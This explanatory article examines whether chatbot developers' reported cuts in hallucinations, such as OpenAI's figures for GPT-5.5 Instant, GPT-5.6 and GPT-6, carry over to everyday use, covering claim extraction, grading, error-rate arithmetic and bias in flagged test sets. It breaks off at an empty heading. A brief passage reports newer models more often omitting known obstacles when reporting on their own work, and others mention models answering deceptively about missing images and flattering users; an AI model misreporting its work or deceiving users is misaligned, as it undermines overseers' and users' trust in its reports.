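# Do Factuality Gains on Developers' Internal Tests Carry Over to Everyday Chatbot Use?

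## What does it mean to say that a chatbot has become more factual?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. They answer almost any question fluently, but some of what they state is false. Developers try to train these errors out, and they often publish a figure at a new release for how much the errors have fallen. The figure usually comes from an internal test set, a private collection of prompts that the developer uses to score its own models. Most people will never type those prompts, so whether they get better answers about a rash or a tax form depends on how far a gain on the test set carries over to other conversations.

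On May 5, 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), reported that the new model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the old one on "high-stakes" prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* repeated both figures for a general audience. Neither figure shows that ChatGPT now makes about half as many mistakes as it did.

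The two figures come from two sets of prompts, both of which OpenAI assembled to be difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model at release, warns that the values "do not reflect production prevalence", where "production" means real users' conversations with the model. The card also describes a third set, which OpenAI calls its primary one, made up of prompts representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations. This set is probably the closest of the three to ordinary use, but the announcement gives no figure for it.

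OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in late June to make it more conversational (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*), and in October it began rolling out GPT-6 to every tier of ChatGPT (Moon, 2026, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*). It still advertises factuality, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* has a section on it. The May figures are therefore more useful as a well-documented example of a kind of claim that developers keep making than as news about a current model.

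### What counts as a hallucination

A factual error is a statement in a model's answer that is false about the world. "Hallucination" has a less consistent meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries used it for any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if that part was true. The word later spread to fluent text that is false about the world, with no source document involved.

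The same answer can be correct under one meaning and a hallucination under the other. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asking it where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who tests general knowledge would mark it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify what counts as true, how much of that the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Evaluators can then label each claim true, false or unknown, and an answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. Liu and colleagues argue that without those details, it is hard to know what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has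 reduced, or whether to expect the same reduction elsewhere.

Other papers define hallucination differently. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), uses "hallucination" only for text that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and "factuality" for whether text is accurate about the world. Under this definition, if a model whose training data ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, it makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) uses a much wider definition, which includes any unqualified statement that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, incorrect or unverified. A true statement with a citation that doesn't support it could count against a model under this wider definition, but not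 in a test that looks only for falsehoods.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", and its help page for users, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, lists wrong dates alongside invented quotations. The task in the GPT-5.5 Instant tests was also to find factual errors, on every prompt set. The "hallucinated claims" in the first figure and the "inaccurate claims" in the second are therefore the same kind of error, and a wrong date counts as one wrong claim, just as an invented court case does.

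### Counting the errors

In this kind of test, a claim is one checkable statement extracted from a longer answer. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868 and won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The year should be 1867. One claim in four is wrong if the evaluator counts the birthplace, the birth year and each prize separately, but one in two is wrong if the evaluator counts only her birth and her career. Liu and colleagues point out that any test of free-form answers has to make this choice. They add that the extraction should preserve hedges, since "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. A grader, sometimes a person but more often another language model, then decides whether each claim is true. OpenAI used a model with access to the web.

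The 52.5% is a relative reduction, meaning the fall in the error rate divided by the old rate. The absolute reduction is the fall itself, in percentage points. A drop in the share of wrong claims from 20% to 9.5% is a relative reduction of 52.5%, and so is a drop from 2% to 0.95%. The first removes about ten wrong claims per hundred claims, and the second about one. The text of the announcement gives no starting rate for either figure, so readers cannot tell from it which example is closer to the truth.

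Error rates also differ in what they count. The claim-level error rate is the share of checked claims that are wrong, and the response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error. OpenAI measured both, and the two figures in the announcement are claim-level rates. A person reading a long answer may care more about the response-level rate, which can be far higher. If a share *p* of claims is wrong, an answer contains *n* claims, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1% of claims wrong and 20 claims in the answer, that is 1 − (0.99)^20, or about 18%.

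| Share of claims that are wrong | Answers with an error, at 5 claims each | At 20 claims each | At 40 claims each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 87% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 55% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 33% |

A large reduction in the error rate per claim can produce only a modest reduction in the share of answers that contain an error. If answers have 20 claims each, halving the claim-level rate from 10% to 5% lowers the share of answers with an error from 88% to 64%, a relative reduction of 27%. If the claim-level rate halves from 2% to 1% but answers grow from 20 claims to 40, the share of answers with an error stays about the same.

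Something close to this happened with GPT-5.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that the new model makes more claims per answer. (If more than about 81% of the old model's claims were correct, a literal 23% rise would take the new one past 100%, so the company may mean 23% fewer wrong claims.) Answers need not grow much longer to produce such a gap. In a hypothetical case where 3% of claims are wrong and each answer contains 20 claims, a 23% fall in the claim-level error rate would reduce the share of answers with an error by only 3% if answers grew to 25 claims.

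The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is probably not true of real answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found that correct and incorrect answers tend to come in runs, with one mistake making the next more likely. When errors cluster, the same number of wrong claims affects fewer answers. If 1% of claims are wrong and each answer contains 20 claims, the share of answers with at least one error could in principle be anywhere from 1%, if every error is in an answer that is entirely wrong, to 20%, if no answer contains more than one. The 18% is near the top of that range, so it is better to treat it as a guide to how fast small error rates add up than as a prediction.

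### Short questions and open-ended requests

"More factual" is ambiguous even for questions with one agreed answer, such as "When was Einstein born?" A tester can write down the answer beforehand and mark a model's response as right, wrong, or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. OpenAI compared two of its older models on SimpleQA, a public benchmark of short factual questions. One model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on the rest. Through knowledge or guessing, o4-mini got slightly more answers right, but gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer false answers, which makes it the better model for someone who will believe whatever it says.

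Some requests, such as explaining Einstein's life or laying out the options for treating back pain, have no answer key. An answer may contain dozens of claims, and two good answers might hardly overlap. The grader therefore has to extract the claims from each answer and check them one at a time. The resulting error rate covers only what the answer states, so it does not change if the model leaves out a warning that a patient needed.

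Correct short answers are a poor guide to accuracy in long ones, even for the same fact. ul Islam and colleagues put the same factual questions to 16 models, once in isolation and once as part of a complex query, and found systematic mismatches between the answers across 600 queries. A model could give Einstein's date of birth when asked for it and then get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where the fact appeared in the answer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that the share of correct facts gradually fell as answers got longer, mainly because the models ran out of facts they knew. Longer answers would then contain more errors, both because they make more claims and because a higher share of those claims are wrong.

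### What would have to carry over

A factuality score also depends on where the prompts came from, and four sources are common. Some test sets sample typical traffic, which includes many requests with few facts to get wrong, such as shortening an email. Others are deliberately hard, like OpenAI's medical, legal and financial prompts, which makes small differences between models easier to detect. Flagged sets consist of past conversations in which users reported an error, so they over-represent what earlier models got wrong. Public benchmarks such as SimpleQA let outsiders repeat the test, but they also let developers prepare for it. OpenAI's primary set falls between typical and hard because it reflects real conversations, but only those dense with facts.

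A gain transfers when it carries over from the test set to other prompts, which can mean three things. The weakest is transfer of direction, meaning that the new model also makes fewer errors on those other prompts. This is the most plausible of the three, but it isn't guaranteed. The GPT-5.5 System Card reports more accurate claims on flagged conversations but an apparent increase in fabricated facts on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI suspects that its procedure for removing personal details from the conversations produced false alarms, so this is weak evidence of a real decline, but it does show that two tests of the same model can give opposite results.

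Transfer in size is the stronger claim that the relative reduction elsewhere is about as large as on the test set. Reductions vary a good deal even within a single company's tests. When GPT-5.3 Instant came out in March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) reported 26.8% fewer hallucinations on high-stakes prompts with web search and 9.6% fewer on flagged conversations without it. Since one model's gain can be nearly three times as large on one test as on another, there is little reason to expect either number to hold in everyday conversation.

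Factuality can also be measured by the error rate that remains. Suppose that wrong claims fall from 20% to 9.5% on a hard test set and from 2% to 1.6% in everyday use. The improvement carries over in direction but not in size, because errors fall by more than half on the test and by only 20% in everyday use. Nobody could have worked out the remaining everyday rate of 1.6% from the test. If everyday errors had instead fallen from 2% to 0.95%, the relative reduction would match the test exactly, but users would see only about one fewer wrong claim per hundred, compared with about ten fewer on the test.

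Which of these matters depends on the decision. To choose between the old model and the new one, it can be enough to know which makes fewer errors. But someone deciding whether to double-check a dose needs the remaining error rate for questions like their own, which neither of the May figures provides. This gap matters because, as Axios noted in its report on the release, people may trust answers more as error rates fall, even though the model can still be wrong.

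## How do developers measure factual errors on their own test sets?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published when the model was released in August 2025, reports that the fast version of GPT-5 gets 9.6% of its factual claims wrong on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, the model it replaced. The card also includes the full instructions OpenAI gave the grader in a related test, so it is a good example of how a developer arrives at such a number. The developer has to make choices at every step, and some of them can change the result a lot.

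### From conversations to answers

The developer first needs prompts. OpenAI calls the prompts in its main GPT-5 test "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations", but it doesn't say in the model's system card how many there are or how it picked them. The wording alone doesn't rule out choosing harder prompts, because OpenAI uses nearly the same phrase in the card for a set of conversations that it deliberately made more challenging, to test whether models produce forbidden content. Nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI did the same with the factuality prompts.

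The mix of prompts affects some error rates more than others. Suppose that 20 out of 100 fact-heavy answers contain a serious error. If the developer adds 100 requests to shorten an email, and those answers contain no factual claims, the share of answers with a serious error falls from 20% to 10%, but the share of claims that are wrong stays the same.

Conversations with a chatbot can contain names, addresses and medical histories, so a developer that wants to reuse them should first remove whatever identifies the user. Removing these details can make the test less accurate. For example, a user might mention a former employer when asking for a cover letter, and the developer's software might replace the employer's name with a placeholder. A model that fills the gap with a plausible company will seem to have invented a fact, although it might have copied the name correctly from the original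 message. OpenAI suspected that false alarms of this kind had affected its GPT-5.5 results. The GPT-5 card does not describe how the company removed identifying details.

OpenAI ran the production-like test with browsing enabled, as it is by default in ChatGPT. It compared gpt-5-main, the fast model that handles most questions, with GPT-4o. It also compared gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, with o3, an older reasoning model. For older models that were still in service, OpenAI used the latest versions, so their scores may differ slightly from those it published when they came out.

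None of these settings quite matches what a ChatGPT user got. At launch, GPT-5 used a router (a program that picks a model for each request) to send harder problems to gpt-5-thinking and most others to gpt-5-main. Smaller "mini" models took over once users reached their usage limits. The card gives error rates of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 9.6% for gpt-5-main, but none for the product as a whole. If the router had split the test prompts evenly and at random between those two models, about 7% of the claims would have been wrong. But the router doesn't choose at random, and OpenAI's chart for this test leaves out the mini models.

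With the settings fixed, each model answers the same prompts. OpenAI calls this an offline evaluation because the messages are set in advance and no user can react. In a real conversation, a user might notice a mistake and ask about it, or accept it and base the next question on it. A fixed set of prompts can include old conversations with several turns, but it can't show how the user would have replied to the new model's answer.

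### From answers to verdicts

OpenAI published its grading instructions only for its tests on public prompts, where o3 graded the responses. For the production-like prompts, a language model with web access also extracted and checked claims, but the system card doesn't include its instructions, which may have been different.

On the public prompts, o3 first reads a prompt and an answer and lists the factual claims. Each claim has to be a sentence that makes sense by itself, with names in place of pronouns. In OpenAI's example, a two-sentence answer about who Barack Obama is yields six claims, including that he is an American politician, an attorney and a member of the Democratic Party. Hardly any model would get these three wrong, but each counts as much as a date or statistic that a model might well get wrong. An answer padded with obvious facts can therefore have a lower error rate than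 a shorter one with the same mistakes.

The instructions also limit which errors can count. The grader must skip anything imaginative, such as events in a short story, and anything unrelated to the subject of the prompt. It lists a repeated claim once, so a false date that appears in four paragraphs is one error. OpenAI asks for "real-world facts" and gives news, people, places and events as examples, so it is unclear how the grader should treat a bug in code or a slip in a calculation, though a user would probably call both mistakes.

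OpenAI then splits the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch to a separate run of o3, along with the original prompt and answer. The grader can search the web up to three times per claim and use one source for several claims. It marks each claim true, false or unsure, and lists the pages it relied on. An answer with 60 claims takes six runs and up to 180 searches, which helps explain why developers leave most of this work to language models. In the production-like test, OpenAI had people check a grader's verdicts, and the people agreed with the grader on 75% of claims.

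Including the original answer keeps extraction errors from counting against the model. For example, an answer might state that a drug "may" cause drowsiness, while the extracted claim drops the "may". If the evidence contradicts the claim but not the answer, the grader is instructed not to count an error. OpenAI makes another allowance when the tested model has no web access. Such a model might state that no reliable information about a person exists online, when there is plenty. The grader has to ignore these statements even if they are false, so that a clumsy expression of ignorance doesn't count as an error.

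"Unsure" verdicts are harder to count. Suppose the grader marks 85 of 100 claims true, 5 false and 10 unsure. The error rate is 5% if the unsure claims stay in the total, 5.6% if the developer drops them, and 15% if it treats them as errors. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which method it used. The choice matters most for obscure subjects, where three searches will often be inconclusive.

In the production-like test, the grader also separated major errors from minor ones. The distinction makes sense because a wrong dose matters more than a wrong middle initial, but the card doesn't define "major". The published instructions don't define it either, since they cover only whether a claim is true.

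Finally, the developer combines the verdicts. It can pool the claims from all answers and calculate one error rate, or calculate a rate for each answer and average those. If one answer has 2 wrong claims out of 40 and another has 1 out of 2, pooling gives 3 out of 42, or about 7%, while averaging 5% and 50% gives 27.5%. OpenAI defines its rate as the percentage of factual claims that contain an error, which suggests that it pools claims. If so, long answers affect the result more than short ones.

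### Wrong claims and wrong answers

For the production-like prompts, OpenAI charted three measurements for each model:

| Model | Claims that are wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Both new models did better than the ones they replaced on both error rates, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which rate is used. On the same prompts, gpt-5-main had a 26% lower share of wrong claims than GPT-4o and a 44% lower share of answers with a major error. For gpt-5-thinking compared with o3, the reductions were 65% and 78%.

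The two rates have different denominators, and only the claim-level rate includes minor errors. Answers from gpt-5-main are also shorter than GPT-4o's, so each has fewer chances to contain an error. If every claim is either correct or incorrect, gpt-5-main's 5.9 correct claims per answer and 9.6% error rate imply about 6.5 claims per answer. The same calculation gives about 7.8 for GPT-4o.

These totals allow a rough estimate of how much each difference contributes. If errors are independent and every answer has the average number of claims, about 1.9% of gpt-5-main's claims would have to contain a major error for 11.6% of its answers to contain one, because 1 − (1 − 0.019)^6.5 is roughly 0.12. For GPT-4o, the share is about 2.9%. Major errors per claim would then have fallen by about 36%, compared with 26% for errors of all kinds. So major errors probably fell faster than minor ones, and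 shorter answers account for the rest of the 44% drop in answers with a major error. Real errors tend to cluster, so the 36% is only approximate.

Shorter answers can also leave out correct claims. GPT-4o made about one wrong claim per answer and gpt-5-main made about 0.6, but gpt-5-main's answers also contained 13% fewer correct claims. Whether that loss matters to users depends on which claims were missing, but OpenAI deserves credit for including the number of correct claims in its chart.

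Counting errors per answer instead of per claim can reverse a ranking. o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, but 22.0% of its answers contained a major error, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. This may be entirely because o3's answers were longer. The differences are small and the chart has no margins of error, so they could also be due to chance.

All of these results come from an offline test. The same card also reports a check against live use, but for sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily) rather than factual errors. In OpenAI's offline test, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. OpenAI then gave gpt-5-main to some real users and examined a random sample of its responses. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

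This gain carried over in direction and roughly in size, though the live results were preliminary and an average score isn't quite a measure of how often a behaviour occurs. The result also tells us little about factual errors, which are harder to detect than flattery because the grader has to look things up. It does show that OpenAI could compare models on live traffic in 2025, but the card reports only offline results for factuality.

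### The same models on public prompts

OpenAI also tested its reasoning models on public prompts from two benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact's questions, which were written by a language model, ask for detailed answers about a specific thing, such as a person or place, or about a broad concept. FActScore's prompts ask for biographies of notable people. OpenAI used only the prompts from these benchmarks and graded the answers with the o3 procedure described above. Because it also published the grading instructions, outsiders could run a similar test.

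OpenAI ran these prompts both with and without browsing. ChatGPT browses by default, but many programs that other companies build on OpenAI's models don't, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. In both settings, gpt-5-thinking made over 80% fewer factual errors than o3. OpenAI didn't include gpt-5-main or GPT-4o in this comparison, so the results don't show whether the fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT improved.

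These prompts are open-ended, as many real requests are, but each one names a subject and asks for facts about it, much like a request for an encyclopedia article. OpenAI lists writing, coding and health among the most common uses of ChatGPT, and a person with a health question might describe symptoms, leave out something important and ask what to do. Notable people and well-known concepts also have plenty written about them online, which probably makes the facts easier for a model with browsing to find and for the grader to confirm. The answers differ in length too, since the models averaged roughly 6 to 9 claims per answer on the production-like prompts, while OpenAI told the grader to expect as many as 100 on the public prompts.

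The GPT-5 system card has results for gpt-5-thinking and o3 on several kinds of prompt, so it can serve as a small test of whether gains on one kind carry over to another. It also includes results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, which OpenAI ran without web access.

| Test | What counts as an error | Reduction from o3 to gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact and FActScore, with or without browsing | A false claim | More than 80% |
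| Production-like prompts, with browsing | A claim with a major or minor error | 65% |
| SimpleQA, without browsing | A wrong answer | 13% |

gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors than o3 on every test, but the improvement was proportionally smaller on production-like prompts. If errors had fallen there by the same proportion as on LongFact and FActScore, o3's 12.7% error rate would have dropped to about 2.5% or less with gpt-5-thinking. The actual rate was 4.5%. Differences in grading could explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI "especially focused" on reducing errors on complex, open-ended, fact-seeking prompts when it trained the model. It added the public tests to measure errors on those prompts, so the gain should be largest there.

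Gains can be much smaller on a different task, such as answering SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts. The share of wrong answers fell from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking, while the share of correct answers rose only from 54% to 55%. Most of the improvement came from abstention, because gpt-5-thinking declined to answer about 5% of the time and o3 almost never did. The fast models improved about as little, from 52% wrong for GPT-4o to 47% for gpt-5-main. Better knowledge of the kind of facts SimpleQA covers was therefore not the main reason gpt-5-thinking was so much more reliable in long answers.

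### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic treats factual errors as one part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for "factual hallucinations" and "input hallucinations". Anthropic also tested whether the model accepts false premises and whether it gives in when a user pushes back. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did better than any other Claude model it had tested on nearly all of its honesty measures.

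Input hallucinations are errors about what the user has given the model, rather than about the world. OpenAI classifies a similar failure as deception. In one test in the GPT-5 card, it removed the images from questions about charts and counted how often a model answered deceptively. The rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking, a far larger improvement than in any of the factuality tests. OpenAI's hallucination rates exclude these results, so the two companies' figures can cover different failures.

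In everyday use, people often ask chatbots questions with false premises or pressure them by insisting on something untrue. FActScore's biography prompts test neither situation. Anthropic's categories therefore cover some conversational errors that a count of false claims in a single answer could miss, but they don't produce an overall error rate for ordinary conversations.

In Anthropic's more recent cards, factuality shares space with many other risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, opens its summary with biological and chemical weapons, the automation of AI research, and cybersecurity. Anthropic's summary for Claude Fable 5.1 also emphasizes catastrophic risk and cyber capabilities. The summary for Claude Sonnet 5 does mention factual reliability, describing hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but it doesn't indicate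 how large the improvement was or what errors remain.

Google relies more on benchmarks. Its FACTS suite averages scores from four parts. FACTS Parametric tests what a model knows from training, FACTS Search tests whether it can find answers online, and FACTS Multimodal involves images. FACTS Grounding gives the model a long document and checks whether the document fully supports its response. Older research on summaries used "hallucination" to mean this kind of unsupported content. Google publishes some of the prompts in each part and keeps the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train for the whole test.

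Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Search and 35% fewer on FACTS Parametric. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score was 68.8%, the highest of the models tested at the time. As with GPT-5, the size of the gain between the same two models depended on the task.

Google also uses SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions that corrects wrong labels, repeated questions and uneven topic coverage in OpenAI's SimpleQA. Google DeepMind presents it as a more precise way to track real progress. Accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the share of questions without a correct answer fell by 39%. That share includes questions the model declined to answer, so factual errors may not have fallen by the same percentage.

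More recent Google documents give factuality less prominence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a model card from August 2026, lists reasoning, coding, tool use, images, languages and long documents as areas of testing, and refers readers to a separate page for further benchmarks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is about severe risks, and the headings of its first ninety pages cover safeguards, misuse and loss of control rather than routine factual errors. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a separate model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

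Among the main OpenAI and Google tests, the one closest to everyday use is also the one that outsiders can't repeat:

| Test | Reported by | Are the prompts public? | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-like conversations | OpenAI | No | Open-ended answers |
| LongFact and FActScore | OpenAI | Yes | Long answers about one subject |
| SimpleQA | OpenAI | Yes | Short answers |
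| SimpleQA Verified | Google DeepMind | Yes | Short answers |
| FACTS Grounding | Google DeepMind | Partly | Open-ended answers based on a document |
| FACTS Search and Parametric | Google DeepMind | Partly | Answers to factual questions |

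## What does a test set built from users' complaints show?

Developers can also find realistic prompts by collecting conversations that users complained about. OpenAI's 37.3% figure for GPT-5.5 Instant came from a set of such flagged conversations, and these sets have since become more prominent. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers only a flagged set. Those in two October cards for other GPT-6 models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also cover only flagged sets.

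OpenAI warns in the Astra card that error rates on these conversations should be "much higher than the true error rates in production". Whether the relative reduction in errors carries over to ordinary use depends on which models' mistakes went into the set and how closely they resemble the mistakes people meet there.

### Two scores for the same answer

OpenAI calculates two error rates on flagged conversations: the response-level rate and the share of answers that repeat the specific error the user reported.

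Suppose a user flagged an answer that said the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933. Construction began that year, and the bridge opened in 1937. If a new model gives the right year but names the wrong chief engineer, its answer still counts as wrong, even though it didn't repeat the flagged error.

A model's overall error rate on flagged conversations and its rate of repeating the reported errors can improve by very different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on these conversations but repeated the reported errors significantly less often. Long answers could produce this pattern because they leave more room for other errors. Suppose the old model repeats the reported error in 30% of its answers and the new one in 15%, while half of each model's answers contain some other error. If the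 two kinds of error are independent, halving the repeated errors lowers the share of answers with any error only from 65% to 57.5%.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August with a new version of Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, and with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, for everyone else. The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares both with GPT-5.5 Instant on the same three kinds of prompts that OpenAI had used in May:

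| Prompts | Fall in error rate with GPT-5.6 Sol | Fall in error rate with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-heavy conversations | About 60% | About 30% |
| Flagged conversations | About 60% | About 30% |
| High-stakes prompts | About 60% | Over 60% |

The 60% for Sol is consistent with the "slightly fewer" errors reported in July because the two cards compare different models. The July card compares an earlier version of Sol with GPT-5.5, while the August card compares a version tuned for chat with GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster model most people had been using.

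OpenAI's announcement, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), reported only the high-stakes result. Answers with at least one error were 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. Luna's improvement was about twice as large as on flagged or fact-heavy conversations. A free-tier user who read only the announcement could not have known about the smaller improvement on those conversations.

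GPT-6 Astra followed in September. On flagged conversations, OpenAI found that it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the errors users had reported. The gains were largest when Astra answered quickly with little reasoning. That is encouraging for everyday use, because OpenAI said in August that the lowest reasoning settings cover "the vast majority of usage" in ChatGPT. But Astra is OpenAI's model for users' most demanding projects, so the people asking it quick factual questions may be a minority.

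OpenAI also included a hallucination rate for Astra in its launch announcement, then changed it twice. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. The first copies listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day OpenAI had restored the original ones. The implied relative reduction rose from 66% to 79%, then returned to 66%.

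It isn't clear which prompts produced those rates. The flagged set is an obvious candidate because it is the only test in the card's hallucination section. But 4.2% would be surprisingly low for conversations chosen because they led to errors, unless it is a share of claims or of repeated errors. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, complained that the card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

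The number of answers tested matters when error rates are small. With 500 answers and an error rate of 4.2%, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points either way, while with 5,000 answers it is about 0.6. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations also vary by up to a few percentage points depending on the model version and the run. A difference of that size could double an error rate of 2%, though it would hardly affect a score of 90%.

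OpenAI trained the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's, and presents them as bringing Astra's advances in factuality to cheaper models. Factuality was less prominent when GPT-6.2 came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has headings for professional work, computer use, coding style and cybersecurity, but none for factuality. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven safety findings at the top of OpenAI's system card, and none concerns false statements about the world. The closest finding is that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work.

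### How an equally accurate model can look better

A test set built from users' complaints contains prompts on which some earlier model failed. If the comparison includes that model, the test is biased against it.

Suppose that models A and B have partly different weaknesses. Of all prompts, 10% are hard for both models, 10% only for A, 10% only for B, and 70% for neither. Each model has a 40% chance of error on a prompt that is hard for it and a 2.5% chance on any other. Both models therefore make errors on 10% of all prompts (20% × 40% + 80% × 2.5%).

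Now the developer keeps only the prompts on which A failed:

| Kind of prompt | Share of all prompts | Share of the flagged set | A's chance of error | B's chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Hard only for A | 10% | 40% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Hard only for B | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Hard for neither | 70% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In this set, 80% of the prompts are hard for A but only 42.5% are hard for B. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so A won't fail on every prompt again. On a fresh run, A gets 32.5% of the prompts wrong and B about 18.4%. B's error rate therefore looks 43% lower, although the two models are equally accurate. If the developer had used B's failures instead, A's error rate would look 43% lower.

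Comparing B with A's recorded answers would be even more misleading, because those answers are all wrong by design. B's errors would seem to have fallen by 82%, and even A would seem to have improved by 67.5% if it simply answered the same prompts again. OpenAI appears to avoid this mistake. It explains in the July card that its figures for older models come from recent versions of them, which implies that it runs those models again.

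The remaining bias depends on how far the models share weaknesses. If every prompt that is hard for A is also hard for B, there is no bias at all. In the table below, each model still makes errors on 10% of all prompts, and only the overlap changes:

| Share of A's hard prompts that are also hard for B | B's error rate on A's failures | How much better B looks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32.5% | 0% |
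| 75% | 25.5% | 22% |
| 50% | 18.4% | 43% |
| 25% | 11.4% | 65% |

Successive models from one company are probably trained on much of the same data and share many gaps in knowledge, so the overlap in a real comparison may well be above 50%. But it could be smaller when a developer changes how a model searches the web or how much it reasons, since that can remove some old weaknesses and add new ones.

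A rough check against the August results suggests that selection added little to the gains on the flagged set. OpenAI found roughly the same reduction in errors there as on fact-heavy conversations, which didn't need a user complaint to be included. The reduction was about 60% for Sol and 30% for Luna on both sets. If selection had inflated the gains, they should have been larger on the flagged set. For instance, if B's chance of error were 60% lower than in the example on every kind of prompt, the set of A's failures would show a reduction of about 77% with a 50% overlap. If it were 30% lower, the set would show a reduction of about 60%.

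One reason may be that most of the flags came from models older than GPT-5.5 Instant, which had been in ChatGPT for only three months. OpenAI attributes the flags to "prior models" and gives no breakdown. The check is also imperfect, because OpenAI describes all three sets as scenarios where the model is most likely to hallucinate. If OpenAI chose the fact-heavy prompts partly because the old model had failed on them, both results could be too high.

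Selection can distort the count of repeated errors even more. Suppose A and B each get a question wrong 40% of the time, but A usually gives one wrong date and B another. If a user of A flagged the error, A may repeat it in nearly 40% of its answers to that question, while B almost never does. B would look far better on repeated errors without being right any more often. This is a less flattering explanation for the July results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. It applies only if many of the flags came from GPT-5.5 or from older models that made the same mistakes.

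### From hard prompts to all conversations

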